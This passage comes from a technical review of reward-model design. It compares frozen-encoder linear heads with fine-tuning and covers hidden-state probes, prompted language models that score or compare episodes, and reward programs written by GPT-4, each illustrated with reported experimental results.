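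Let $p$ be the reward the predictor gives for a raised block and $q$ the reward for a closed gripper. Any $p$ and $q$ that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly. The weights are $p$ and $q/3$, so among these fits a penalty on squared weights selects the one with the smallest $p^2 + q^2/9$, which is $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$. Plain gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, reaches the same solution. The gripper gets nine times as much credit as the block, even though the labels fit any split equally well. If the encoder instead made the block feature three times as large as the gripper feature, the block would get nine times as much credit as the gripper.

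An agent that closes its gripper on nothing should get a reward of 0. The table gives the reward it would get from a predictor that uses this encoder and is fit by minimizing the summed squared errors plus a penalty of $p^2 + q^2/9$.

| Labelled trials | Reward for closing the gripper on nothing |
|---|---|
| The original 20 | 0.89 |
| The original 20 and 1,000 more of the same kind | 0.90 |
| The original 20 and 1 with a closed, empty gripper | 0.45 |
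| The original 20 and 5 with a closed, empty gripper | 0.15 |

Adding a thousand ordinary trials makes the reward slightly worse, because they weaken the penalty without separating the two features. The error halves after adding just one trial that separates them. For this kind of mistake, choosing which episodes to label therefore matters far more than labeling more of them.

Du and colleagues describe the same mechanism as an advantage. Upstream training scales up the features that were useful on earlier tasks, so a penalised fit on the new task relies on them more. This saves labels when the new reward depends on those features. When it doesn't, the predictor's scores reflect a preference from the earlier tasks that nobody expressed in the target labels. Two predictors trained on identical labels can then score new behaviour differently because their base models differ.

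### Which assumptions researchers have checked

Most tests of this theory concern tasks other than reward prediction. Saunshi and colleagues tested linear heads on sentiment and news topics, Aghajanyan and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension on language-understanding tasks, and Fukuchi and colleagues tested adapters on pictures and questions about them. Sentiment is the closest of these to a reward because it is also a judgment of quality. But reviewers state their own judgment openly in the review, while a reward model has to judge a response that usually contains no assessment of its own quality.

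The reward is known to be linear only in experiments designed that way. Zhu and colleagues used simulated data, and Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva needed only 12 labels in small environments built with exactly linear rewards. None of these papers measures the effective dimension, the diversity of the upstream data or the error floor for a reward learned from human judgments.

The effective dimension and the noise are fairly easy to estimate. A researcher can train heads on growing subsets of the labels, with the encoder frozen and the penalty fixed, and plot the error on held-out scores against $1/n$. If the theory holds, the points lie close to a straight line. The line's slope gives a rough estimate of the effective dimension multiplied by the noise, and its value at $1/n = 0$ is the noise plus any error that more labels would not remove. The researcher can estimate the noise separately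 by asking the expert to score some episodes twice. Diversity is harder to measure because it compares a learned representation with the true one, which nobody knows for human judgments.

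## Comparisons of frozen features and fine-tuning

To find out whether fine-tuning improves an encoder's features or distorts them, researchers keep the labels the same and vary which weights they train.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

To turn a pretrained language model into a reward model, developers usually replace its word-prediction layer with a new, randomly initialized head that outputs one number. The head's first scores are therefore wrong for nearly every episode. If the encoder's weights can change too, gradient descent corrects part of the error by changing them.

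Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed the consequences in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Suppose a robot lifts red and blue blocks. The encoder outputs a single feature, which is $b_{\text{red}}$ when a red block is off the table, $b_{\text{blue}}$ when a blue block is, and 0 otherwise. After pretraining, $b_{\text{red}}$ and $b_{\text{blue}}$ are both 1. Any lifted block should get a reward of 1, so the best head multiplies the feature by $w = 1$. The labelled episodes happen to show only red blocks.

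With the encoder frozen, training moves $w$ to 1, which is also correct for blue blocks. With fine-tuning, any $w$ and $b_{\text{red}}$ whose product is 1 fit the labels. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $w^2 - b_{\text{red}}^2$ constant, so their final values depend on the head's initial weight. No label involves a blue block, so $b_{\text{blue}}$ stays at 1.

| Starting $w$ | Final $w$ | Final $b_{\text{red}}$ | Score for a lifted red block | Score for a lifted blue block |
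|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three predictors fit the labels perfectly, but only the middle one is right about blue blocks. Kumar and colleagues address this by training the head first with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuning both. The head already nearly fits the labels when fine-tuning begins, so the errors are small and the encoder changes little.

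They tested this on ten image-classification datasets that included test pictures unlike the training pictures. On average, ordinary fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than training only a linear head on familiar pictures, but 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Training the head before fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar pictures and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. The same kind of shift occurs for a reward model whenever an agent learns behaviour absent from the labelled episodes.

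### Few labels and noisy labels

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for language reward models. The frozen-feature predictors were decision trees or a small neural network with fewer than 600,000 weights, and they took 2,048 numbers from the language model Gemma 2B as input. The fine-tuned models were Gemma 2B itself, trained with LoRA, and the much smaller GPT-2. The training sets ranged from 500 to 10,000 comparisons of responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. An existing reward model supplied the comparisons in place of people, so the researchers could set the error rate at about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45%.

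The frozen-feature predictors beat GPT-2 in every setting. They also matched or beat the fine-tuned Gemma model when labels were few or very noisy, and their results varied less from run to run. They performed about as well as fine-tuned Gemma in every setting on the Harmless data, but Gemma did better on the Helpful data as labels became more numerous and more accurate.

Label noise has a similar effect to having fewer labels. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong at random, each label carries roughly $(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much information as a correct one, so 10,000 comparisons with 45% errors carry about as much information as 120 with 5% errors. This is only a rough equivalence here, because Sun and colleagues made errors more likely on pairs of similar quality, as they probably are for people.

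The experiment doesn't establish why the two datasets differ. Gemma's features may represent harmfulness more directly than helpfulness, since a refusal is easy to distinguish from dangerous instructions, while helpfulness depends on many details of the response. Human judgments might also not give the same pattern, because the labels came from a reward model that is itself a fine-tuned language model.

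Using frozen features took much less time than fine-tuning. With 10,000 training comparisons and 4,000 test samples, the decision trees took 8 seconds and the small network 28 seconds on ordinary processors, while fine-tuning Gemma took 79 minutes on a Tesla V100 GPU. The shorter times exclude computing the features, but researchers can compute them once and reuse them for every new predictor.

### Judging one criterion at a time

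A rubric breaks a judgment into separate criteria, such as whether a response gives the correct formula or explains its assumptions. The reward is a weighted sum of the criteria that the response meets. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict whether a response meets a criterion, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The input was the hidden state (a layer's vector of internal numbers) at the last token of a prompt containing the question, response and criterion.

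They also fine-tuned each language model to write out GPT-4o's verdicts, then trained new probes on the fine-tuned model's features. Comparing these with the original probes shows whether fine-tuning improved the features. The table gives weighted accuracy on general prompts and macro-F1 on science questions. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for each verdict, that account for both false alarms and misses, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

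| Qwen3 model size | General prompts, original features | General prompts, fine-tuned features | Science, original features | Science, fine-tuned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.796 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| 4 billion | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| 8 billion | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.864 | 0.861 |

Fine-tuning improved the features of only the smallest model. It made the other models' features slightly worse, although most of the differences are too small to matter in practice.

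Fine-tuning helped more when the model had to write its verdict. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts improved from 0.518 to 0.902 on general prompts, better than its probe, and from 0.443 to 0.708 on science questions, still well below the probe's 0.835. The original model evidently computed much of the information needed to judge the responses but seldom turned it into the right written verdict. Results from prompting alone can therefore understate what a model's features contain.

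The science probe needed few labels. Its macro-F1 was 0.767 when trained on 50 questions (about 750 labels), 0.805 on 100 questions, and 0.834 on 1,000 questions (about 15,000 labels). Replacing the linear head with a small neural network raised the score only from 0.834 to 0.840. More labels of the same kind would probably not help much either.

Xie and colleagues then used a probe as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained it on 3,766 labels for 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. The algorithm was GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o's average score for the trained model's responses rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts led to a score of 0.594 and took 25 hours of judging time, compared with 2.3 hours for the probe. Using the probe shortened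 the whole training run only from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because judging is only part of the work.

This comparison favours the probe in one respect, because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's labels and graded the final responses, while the larger judge was not trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. But in a blind comparison with the untrained model, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained model's response for 72 of 100 prompts, so the improvement was not just a product of GPT-4o's grading.

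Probes that agreed better with the labels did not always make better rewards. The probes on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were more accurate on the fixed test set, but reinforcement learning with them reached only 0.588 and 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes scored many responses close to the maximum, so GRPO had little difference in scores to learn from. Developers therefore also need to check how much a predictor's scores vary among responses to the same prompt.

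### Using the hidden states of the model that wrote the response

A reward model normally processes the finished response as text. The model that wrote the response has already computed its own hidden states, and these may contain signs of confidence or confusion that the text doesn't show. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a reward model called SWIFT on these states. For each token $t$, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. One linear function of this vector gives a reward $r_t$, and another, squeezed between 0 and 1, gives a weight $g_t$. The response's score is the weighted average

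$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SWIFT has about 270,000 trainable parameters and needs little computation. Guo and colleagues trained it separately for each dataset and each response-writing model, on 6,000 questions with eight responses each. Each training run therefore used 48,000 labels of whether a response reached the known correct answer, far more than an expert could produce by hand in an afternoon. SWIFT's accuracy was still rising at 6,000 questions.

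SWIFT was compared with EurusRM-7B, a reward model fine-tuned on the same questions and responses. In best-of-N sampling on the MATH dataset, the responses SWIFT selected were correct 57.5% of the time on average, versus 51.1% for the fine-tuned model. On questions about computer code, the figures were 71.7% and 63.7%. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, they were nearly equal at 89.0% and 88.4%.

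Besides freezing the encoder, SWIFT uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the response, while EurusRM-7B processes the text with a different base model. The gap between them may come mostly from the extra information in those hidden states. To separate this effect from that of freezing, researchers could fine-tune a copy of the response-writing model as a reward model on the same labels.

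A preliminary test helps explain how 270,000 weights can be learned from 48,000 labels. Guo and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each response, kept only the 50 directions in which they varied most, and trained a linear classifier on 3,000 mathematics problems. It detected correct responses with about 80% accuracy at every layer, although the model gets only about 47% of such problems right. Much of the useful information therefore lies in a few high-variance directions, and ridge regression needs few labels when this is the case.

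*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states to predict the average reward a model will earn on a prompt. Reinforcement learning algorithms subtract this average from each reward, so that a response gets no credit just because its prompt was easy. The standard algorithm PPO estimates the average with a critic, a second network often as large as the model being trained. The paper's method, POISE, replaces the critic with ridge regression on about 5,000 numbers. These come from the hidden states at the end of the prompt and at the end of the model's reasoning, along with three measures of its uncertainty about the next word. A program that checks answers supplies the rewards, so the method uses no human labels.

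Deeper heads brought little benefit. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ridge regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the measured averages. Seven neural networks with one to nine layers had correlations of 0.754 to 0.814, although two of them had slightly smaller average errors than ridge regression. Correlations also varied little with the choice of Qwen3 layer, ranging from 0.807 to 0.834 across the 18 layers tested.

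Choi and colleagues also trained ridge regression and a critic on the same 4,096 examples in 20 combinations of model and dataset. They fine-tuned all of the critic's weights, except with the largest model, where they used LoRA instead. Ridge regression had the smaller average error in 16 combinations and the higher correlation in 18. On programming problems with the Qwen3 model, its correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.06 for the critic.

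However, this critic received only the prompt, while ridge regression also used hidden states from a response. In a separate test on mathematics problems, ridge regression on the prompt's hidden states alone reached a correlation of 0.57, below the 0.68 that the fine-tuned critic reached on similar problems. Much of ridge regression's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra input, not from freezing the encoder.

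In full reinforcement learning runs, PPO's critic also used the response as the model wrote it. POISE averaged 58.1 over 17 benchmarks with the Qwen3 model, compared with 57.2 for PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, POISE averaged 49.9 and PPO 49.3. These differences are small, but POISE does not require training a second large model.

POISE has to predict each response's baseline from a different response to the same prompt. If it used the response's own hidden states, the prediction would be high for good responses, and subtracting it would cancel part of the credit they deserve. When Choi and colleagues tried this, the average score on seven mathematics tests fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

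### Five and ten preferences for a robot

The experiments described so far used hundreds or thousands of labels. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) tested robot reward predictors with as few as five preferences. A simulated arm carried a block, cup or utensil near objects such as a stove, a laptop or a person. What matters in these tasks depends on the context; for example, distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot.

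The calibrated-features method starts from a few hand-written features, such as distance from the stove, and learns how the context changes each one. Each calibrated feature is trained on questions about which of two situations shows the robot better respecting that feature, given the context. Training used 100 such questions when the context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. To learn a new reward, the method freezes the calibrated features and trains a linear head on a handful of overall preferences. The comparison method used the same number of questions before this step to learn a shared representation from up to 50 other rewards. A program answered all the questions.

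With five preferences, the frozen calibrated features ranked 75% to 86% of new pairs correctly, depending on the task, while the best version of the comparison method ranked 65% to 75% correctly. With ten preferences, the frozen features ranked 81% to 87% correctly and the comparison method ranked 69% to 78% correctly.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared freezing with fine-tuning for both calibrated features and a shared representation. The calibrated features did better frozen, especially with few preferences. Freezing the shared representation made little difference with five or ten preferences, but fine-tuning it did better with more. This is probably because the calibrated features already captured almost exactly what the new reward depended on, while the shared representation still had errors that more labels could correct.

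The five preferences do not include the 100 to 300 upstream labels used to learn the features, or the work of choosing the hand-written features. Those labels can be fairly quick to collect. In a study with 12 people, the researchers expected 100 questions about one feature to take 8 to 10 minutes. Participants rated the learned features as closer to what they wanted than the uncalibrated ones, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. Only half of the participants described the same general preference about distance from a person, so a robot may need to learn some features separately for each user.

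### Compromises between freezing and fine-tuning

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces GRM, a method designed to limit the distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. GRM fine-tunes the language model but keeps its original word-predicting layer next to the new reward head. Training minimises a weighted sum of the usual preference loss and a text-generation loss, for example one that falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response. The hidden states must therefore stay useful for generating text while they become useful for predicting reward. GRM was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on kinds of data absent from training, particularly when preference labels were scarce. It also reduced overoptimisation. However, the extra loss doesn't remove biases that the base model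 already had.

*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) limits changes to the pretrained model more directly, by freezing some layers and training low-rank corrections to others. With as few as 400 million parameters, its models rivalled some models about 175 times their size on reasoning and safety comparisons, but did less well on general conversation.

Another compromise is to freeze the language model and keep updating a small part of the reward model while the agent learns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces one version of this, called R2M. It adds an attention layer that takes in the agent's current hidden states, and updates only this layer and the head. For the 8-billion-parameter models they used, the attention layer has about 34 million weights, or 0.4% of the reward model.

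R2M uses no new human labels. After each training step, it pairs the responses that it scored highest and lowest for each prompt and trains on them as preference pairs. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores, which otherwise shrink as the agent's responses become more alike.

Huang and colleagues compared this with other ways of treating the reward model, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's output to a reference. The dialogue results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and are corrected for response length. The summarisation results are for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

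| Treatment of the reward model | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Full retraining on preference pairs beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Head updates during reinforcement learning | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Head and attention-layer updates (R2M) | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating only the head helped slightly in dialogue but did considerable harm in summarisation, and full retraining had the same effects. The number of trainable weights therefore doesn't explain R2M's advantage. The agent's hidden states seem to matter more, because replacing them with random noise lowered the dialogue result to 25.4%. The new layer also needs training. When Huang and colleagues added it untrained, the result was 24.4%, worse than with the original reward model.

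In this experiment, accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, even though training a reward model on its own rankings could reinforce its mistakes. The pairs came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so this result doesn't show whether R2M would correct a mistake that the original reward model makes consistently.

### When to freeze and when to fine-tune

A rough calculation combines the amount of noise, the number of labels and the quality of the features. Let $f$ be the error floor of the frozen features, which no number of labels removes. Suppose that fine-tuning removes this error but raises the effective dimension from $d_F$ to $d_T$. With noise variance $s^2$ and $n$ labels, the errors are about $f + s^2 d_F/n$ for the frozen encoder and $s^2 d_T/n$ for the fine-tuned one. They are equal when

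$$n = \frac{s^2 (d_T - d_F)}{f}.$$

With $s^2 = 1$, $d_F = 50$, $d_T = 500$ and $f = 0.1$, fine-tuning becomes the better choice above 4,500 labels. Doubling the noise variance raises this threshold to 9,000. With the original noise variance but features that suit the task better, so that $f = 0.01$, the threshold is 45,000. Sun and colleagues' results fit this pattern if $f$ is larger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. These numbers are only illustrative, since none of these studies measured $d_T$ for a reward model, and fine-tuning may not remove all of $f$.

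As labels are added, the accuracy of a head trained on frozen features may level off well below the rate at which experts agree with each other. In that case, $f$ is probably large, and fine-tuning or a different encoder is worth trying. If accuracy is still rising, as it was for SWIFT, more labels may be enough.

The formula applies when the predictor will score episodes similar to the labelled ones. When the new episodes differ, Kumar and colleagues' results favour freezing the encoder, or at least training the head before fine-tuning. But a head on a frozen encoder can still perform worse on unfamiliar data. The macro-F1 of Xie and colleagues' science probe fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on responses from two unfamiliar language models.

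A linear head is quick to retrain when the agent's behaviour changes. POISE does this at every training step, and its predictions stayed about equally accurate throughout training. But a program supplies POISE with new rewards at every step. When an expert provides the labels, judging each new episode still takes a minute, even though retraining takes seconds, so it makes sense to save some of the expert's time for episodes the agent produces later in training.

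## Experiments with prompted language models that score or write rewards

Even a small linear head needs people to label enough episodes to fit its weights, a step that prompting a language model avoids. Researchers have used prompted models to score every episode while an agent trains, to compare pairs of episodes so that a separate reward predictor can learn from the comparisons, and to write the reward as a short computer program. These uses differ greatly in how often they call the language model. If an agent trains on 100,000 episodes, scoring every episode takes 100,000 calls. One experiment with comparisons was limited to 2,000 pairs, and the best-known code-writing method generates 400 programs per task.

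### Scoring episodes from a prompt

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to predict reward in three small tasks. Their prompt contains a description of the task, the user's objective, a text account of the episode, and a question asking whether the episode meets the objective. The user states the objective once, before training, in words or through examples. A program fills in the account of each episode and turns the answer "Yes" into a reward of 1 and "No" into 0.

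The first task was the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, here the agent, accepts or rejects the offer. If the agent rejects it, neither player gets anything. Kwon and colleagues invented users with different rules, such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the sum or any offer below $10, and checked the predicted rewards on 50 new offers. For comparison, they trained a small neural network from scratch on the same examples, given as numbers. They kept the version that did best on the 50 test offers, which gave the network a slight advantage.

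With ten labelled examples and no explanations, the network did about as well as GPT-3. Rules this simple need few labels anyway. Suppose a program is given that the user rejects offers below some cutoff, and that the cutoff and the offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If it places the cutoff halfway between the highest rejected share and the lowest accepted share in its examples, it misclassifies about 17% of new offers after one example and 4% after ten.

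When the user gave one example with a short explanation, GPT-3's accuracy stayed high while the network's fell. Removing the explanation cut GPT-3's labelling accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of the trained agents by about 29.

In this game, prompting saved no labels when the labels were only yes-or-no answers. The saving depended on the explanation, which is also a human judgment and can carry much more information than a yes or no. For example, if a user rejects $8 out of $40, that choice fits both a rule against shares below 30% and a rule against amounts below $10. If the user adds that a fifth is too small a share, only the first rule remains plausible. The network accepted only numbers, so it could not use the explanation. A fair count would include one label, one explanation, and the time the user spent on both. It would also mention the human demonstrations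 and ratings that OpenAI had already used to train this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions.

The second task used matrix games and gave GPT-3 no examples. In these games, two players each pick one of two actions, and a table lists both players' rewards for each of the four outcomes. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 which outcomes satisfied a well-known criterion, such as the greatest total reward, and prompted it to define the criterion and reason step by step. They counted an answer as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome. GPT-3 averaged 61% accuracy, compared with 19% when the prompt left out the criterion.

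An agent's task is easier because it has to find only one correct outcome. The agents always found one when the criterion was total reward or equal rewards, and 75% of the time for Pareto-optimality (neither player can gain without the other losing) and Rawlsian fairness (the worse-off player gets as much as possible). Some of the games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, are famous, and GPT-3 may partly have reproduced solutions from its training text. When the researchers shuffled which rewards went with which actions, GPT-3's accuracy fell for most criteria. They also tuned the prompt's wording on one of the four games by checking GPT-3's answers against known solutions.

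The third task was a longer negotiation, in which the agent and a partner divide books, hats and balls that each of them values differently. The user wanted the agent to negotiate in one of four styles: versatile (never repeating a proposal), stubborn (repeating the same proposal), competitive (ending with more points than its partner) or push-over (ending with fewer). The prompt contained three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation. GPT-3 labelled 90% of episodes correctly, compared with 50% for a network trained on the same three examples. Agents trained with GPT-3's labels showed the desired style 80% of the time, compared with 33% for those trained with the network's labels and 84% for those trained on the true reward. The network needed hundreds of additional labels to match GPT-3's labelling accuracy.

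Labelling accuracy could be a misleading guide to how well agents did in this task. For the versatile style, the network was about as accurate as GPT-3, but only because it answered "no" 96% of the time and "no" was correct for about 70% of the episodes. An agent can learn little from a reward that is almost always 0, and the network's agents did much worse than GPT-3's. The much smaller GPT-2 labelled about 15 points less accurately than GPT-3, but its agents did 49 points worse.

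Kwon and colleagues also varied the prompt for the stubborn style. Accuracy was 97% with the original prompt, 93% with different example negotiations and 91% with synonyms for "stubborn". Changing or removing the explanations lowered accuracy to 79%.

All these users were programs with exact rules. In a pilot study, ten people each chose a style, labelled three negotiations and explained their answers. They then rated how well agents matched their chosen style on a scale from 1 to 5. Agents trained on a person's own answers averaged 3.7, and agents trained on the reversed answers averaged 1.6. The prompt evidently conveyed the direction of each person's preference, but the study didn't compare prompting with any other method of learning from the same three answers.

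### Steering a model with labelled examples

Xie and colleagues' probes showed that a model's hidden states can contain a better judgment than its written answer. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes how to use labelled examples to change the hidden states and so improve the model's own answer. The method works on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has several hundred of them.

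The method first turns each labelled example into a question about whether a response meets a criterion, or which of two responses meets it better. It runs the model on every question and records the output $z_h$ of each head $h$ at the last token. It then averages these outputs over the $n$ examples:

$$\mu_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_h(\text{example } i).$$

Next, the method chooses which heads to change. Each head starts with some probability of being selected. The method tries random selections and raises the probabilities of the heads in selections that lead to correct answers on labelled examples. It repeats this for 600 steps.

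To score a new response, the method prompts the model to judge whether the response meets the criterion. While the model processes this prompt, the method replaces the outputs of the selected heads with their stored averages. The reward is the probability the model then assigns to the word "Yes". Some robot reward models also use this kind of score. The weights never change, but choosing among several hundred heads is also a way of fitting the labels.

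The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench for two models that process both text and images.

| Method | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 57.9% | 72.0% |
| Prompt with eight examples | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Activation reward model | 68.8% | 77.2% |

Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt made LLaVA-OneVision no better than guessing. On ordinary chat questions, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 43.4%. The cause is unclear, but each example adds a question and two full responses, and this model may not handle such long prompts well. Labelled examples in a prompt can therefore reduce accuracy, which seldom happens when a regularised head is trained on a few more labels of the same kind.

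With 130 labelled examples, fine-tuning the Qwen model with LoRA gave 73.6% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the activation method. The researchers tested only one LoRA setting, with three passes through the data, so a better-tuned version might close the gap. The activation method reached 76.1% with 12 examples, and the next 118 added only about one point. Compared with prompting without examples, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 78.9% on reasoning questions but lowered it from 58.6% to 57.1% on tricky chat questions.

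The 130 examples are for each of RewardBench's four categories, so the full result may have used as many as 520 labels. These labels came from the same benchmark as the test questions, which makes the task easier than judging unfamiliar material.

The same paper introduces PreferenceHack, a test of whether superficial features mislead reward models. Each pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one that GPT-4o-mini has made longer, reformatted as a list or rewritten in a more positive tone. Each type of change has 80 labelled training pairs and 920 test pairs. The table shows how often each judge preferred the correct answer in the text-only part of the test.

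| Change to the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, eight examples | Qwen, activation reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 3.9% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 78.4% |
| Formatted as a list | 48.0% | 41.6% | 47.4% | 68.3% |
| More positive tone | 92.4% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 96.7% |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that is wrong 98.6% of the time already separates the two kinds of answer almost perfectly. A few labels are enough to show that its choices should be reversed. Also, GPT-4o-mini had always lengthened the wrong answer in the training and test pairs for length, so a judge that had only learned to prefer shorter answers would do well too. Testing on pairs in which the correct answer is longer would show whether the method had reduced the bias or only reversed it.

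### Labels behind a short prompt

Examples in a prompt may come from a much larger labelled collection. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied trained reward models on four Indian languages with little text online: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. The models had been trained on preferences mostly in widely used languages, and their accuracy in these four was often close to chance. In Bodo, one model gave a safe refusal to explain car theft a lower score (−3.64) than an unsafe answer (−2.45), although it ranked the same responses correctly in English.

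RELIC adds to the prompt eight labelled examples from related languages with more text, such as Hindi and Bengali. A retriever, a small model that searches a collection for useful texts, picks different examples for each response. To train it, Ghosal and colleagues took a labelled response in the target language and found the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad ones in the related language. They put each of the 625 possible pairs of one good and one bad example in the prompt and had the reward model score the response. The retriever learned to rank first the pair that most raised a good response's score or most lowered a bad one's.

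On safety questions in Santali, an 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 43.8% of the time without examples, 46.7% with examples chosen by an older type of trained retriever, and 67.9% with examples chosen by RELIC. RELIC did best in all 24 combinations of language, dataset and reward model, with accuracies from 57.9% to 77.7%. Poorly chosen examples sometimes hurt accuracy. In Odia, randomly chosen examples lowered the same model's accuracy on safety questions from 62.5% to 56.5%.

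The prompt contains only eight examples, but the method uses 1,000 labelled examples in the target language and 5,000 in each related language. The reward models had also already learned from many human preferences. Ghosal and colleagues produced the examples by translating English datasets and checking the translations, so they needed no new judgments from speakers of these languages. A community whose idea of a good answer differs from the English-language raters' would still have to supply its own labels.

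*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) starts from 3,000 human comparisons and uses text generated by the language model to make more training pairs from them. The method is more than prompting because it changes the model's weights. It first fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions with written reasoning. The model then judges each labelled pair several times, with different prompts and random seeds and without access to the label. Judgments that match the label count as right. If two are right and three are wrong, combining each right judgment with each wrong one gives six training pairs from a single human comparison. Training makes the right judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with more weight on pairs of judgments that the model wrote with high confidence.

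The resulting model scored 80.4% on RewardBench. The untrained model scored 65.0%, and a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same 3,000 comparisons scored 61.2%. On a medical dataset, GFRIEND scored 83% and the Bradley-Terry model 68%. These gaps probably overstate GFRIEND's advantage, because the Bradley-Terry model seems to have been unusually weak. It scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two other benchmarks where guessing gives 50%.

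When Zhao, Bai and Zhao gave all pairs of judgments equal weight, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 66.2%, below the conventional model's 68.5%. It's surprising that weighting should account for the entire gain over the conventional model, because with the confidence levels they suggest, their formula never gives one pair more than twice the weight of another. Also, the 3,000 comparisons for the general benchmarks were a high-quality subset of 80,000, and 3,000 ordinary comparisons might have helped less.

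### Comparisons by a language model

Calling a language model for every episode is slow and expensive. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini only to compare pairs of ten-step clips from simulated robot tasks. Each clip was a list of coordinates for the gripper, the object and the target. A separate reward predictor learned from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss and scored everything else. They call the method RL-SaLLM-F.

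The simplest version of this approach failed. Early in training, both clips usually show the robot failing, and it is hard to tell which is better. On a button-pressing task, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a scripted teacher (a program that picks the clip with the higher true reward) on only 58% of pairs, and the agent performed poorly throughout training.

Tu and colleagues then asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the clips the second time, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. This raised agreement to 65%. If two independent answers are each right 58% of the time, they are right about 66% of the time when they match, so the improvement is close to what repetition alone would give. In the full method, the check discarded 34% to 38% of pairs across four tasks.

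A second addition helped more. GPT-4o-mini took the better clip of each pair and wrote an imaginary one that started from the same position but came closer to the goal. The reward predictor learned to prefer the imaginary clip. It may be physically impossible, but the predictor can still learn from it which positions are good, and the agent never has to imitate it. Agreement with the scripted teacher on real clips rose to 72%. Part of this rise is indirect, because a better reward leads to a better agent, whose clips differ more clearly.

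If the errors are random, a label that is right 72% of the time carries about a seventh as many bits of information as a perfect one. Agents trained this way still succeeded about as often as agents trained by PEBBLE, an established preference-learning method, with labels from the scripted teacher, though they learned more slowly on some of the eight tasks. Success rates were much lower without the imaginary clips, so they seem to have made up for many of the labelling errors. The larger GPT-4o model produced better labels and better agents on the one task where the researchers tried it, but it cost about 20 times as much.

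RL-SaLLM-F uses no human target labels, but it needs exact coordinates for everything relevant to the task, including the target. On a physical robot, a camera system would have to estimate these coordinates. The goals were also simple enough to state in a phrase, such as opening a drawer, so the results provide little evidence about preferences that people find hard to put into words.

### Writing the reward as code

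A reward program can score any number of episodes with very little computation. A program for lifting a block might add points as the gripper approaches the block and more as the block rises. People can read and correct the program, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. But the program can only use quantities that a simulator or sensor provides.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write reward programs for 29 simulated robot tasks. GPT-4 receives a task description and the simulator code that defines the available quantities, then writes 16 candidate rewards. Eureka trains an agent on each working candidate. A fitness function measures how well each agent performs the real task, and the best candidate goes back into the prompt with statistics from its training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle runs for five rounds. Five independent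 runs produce 400 candidates per task.

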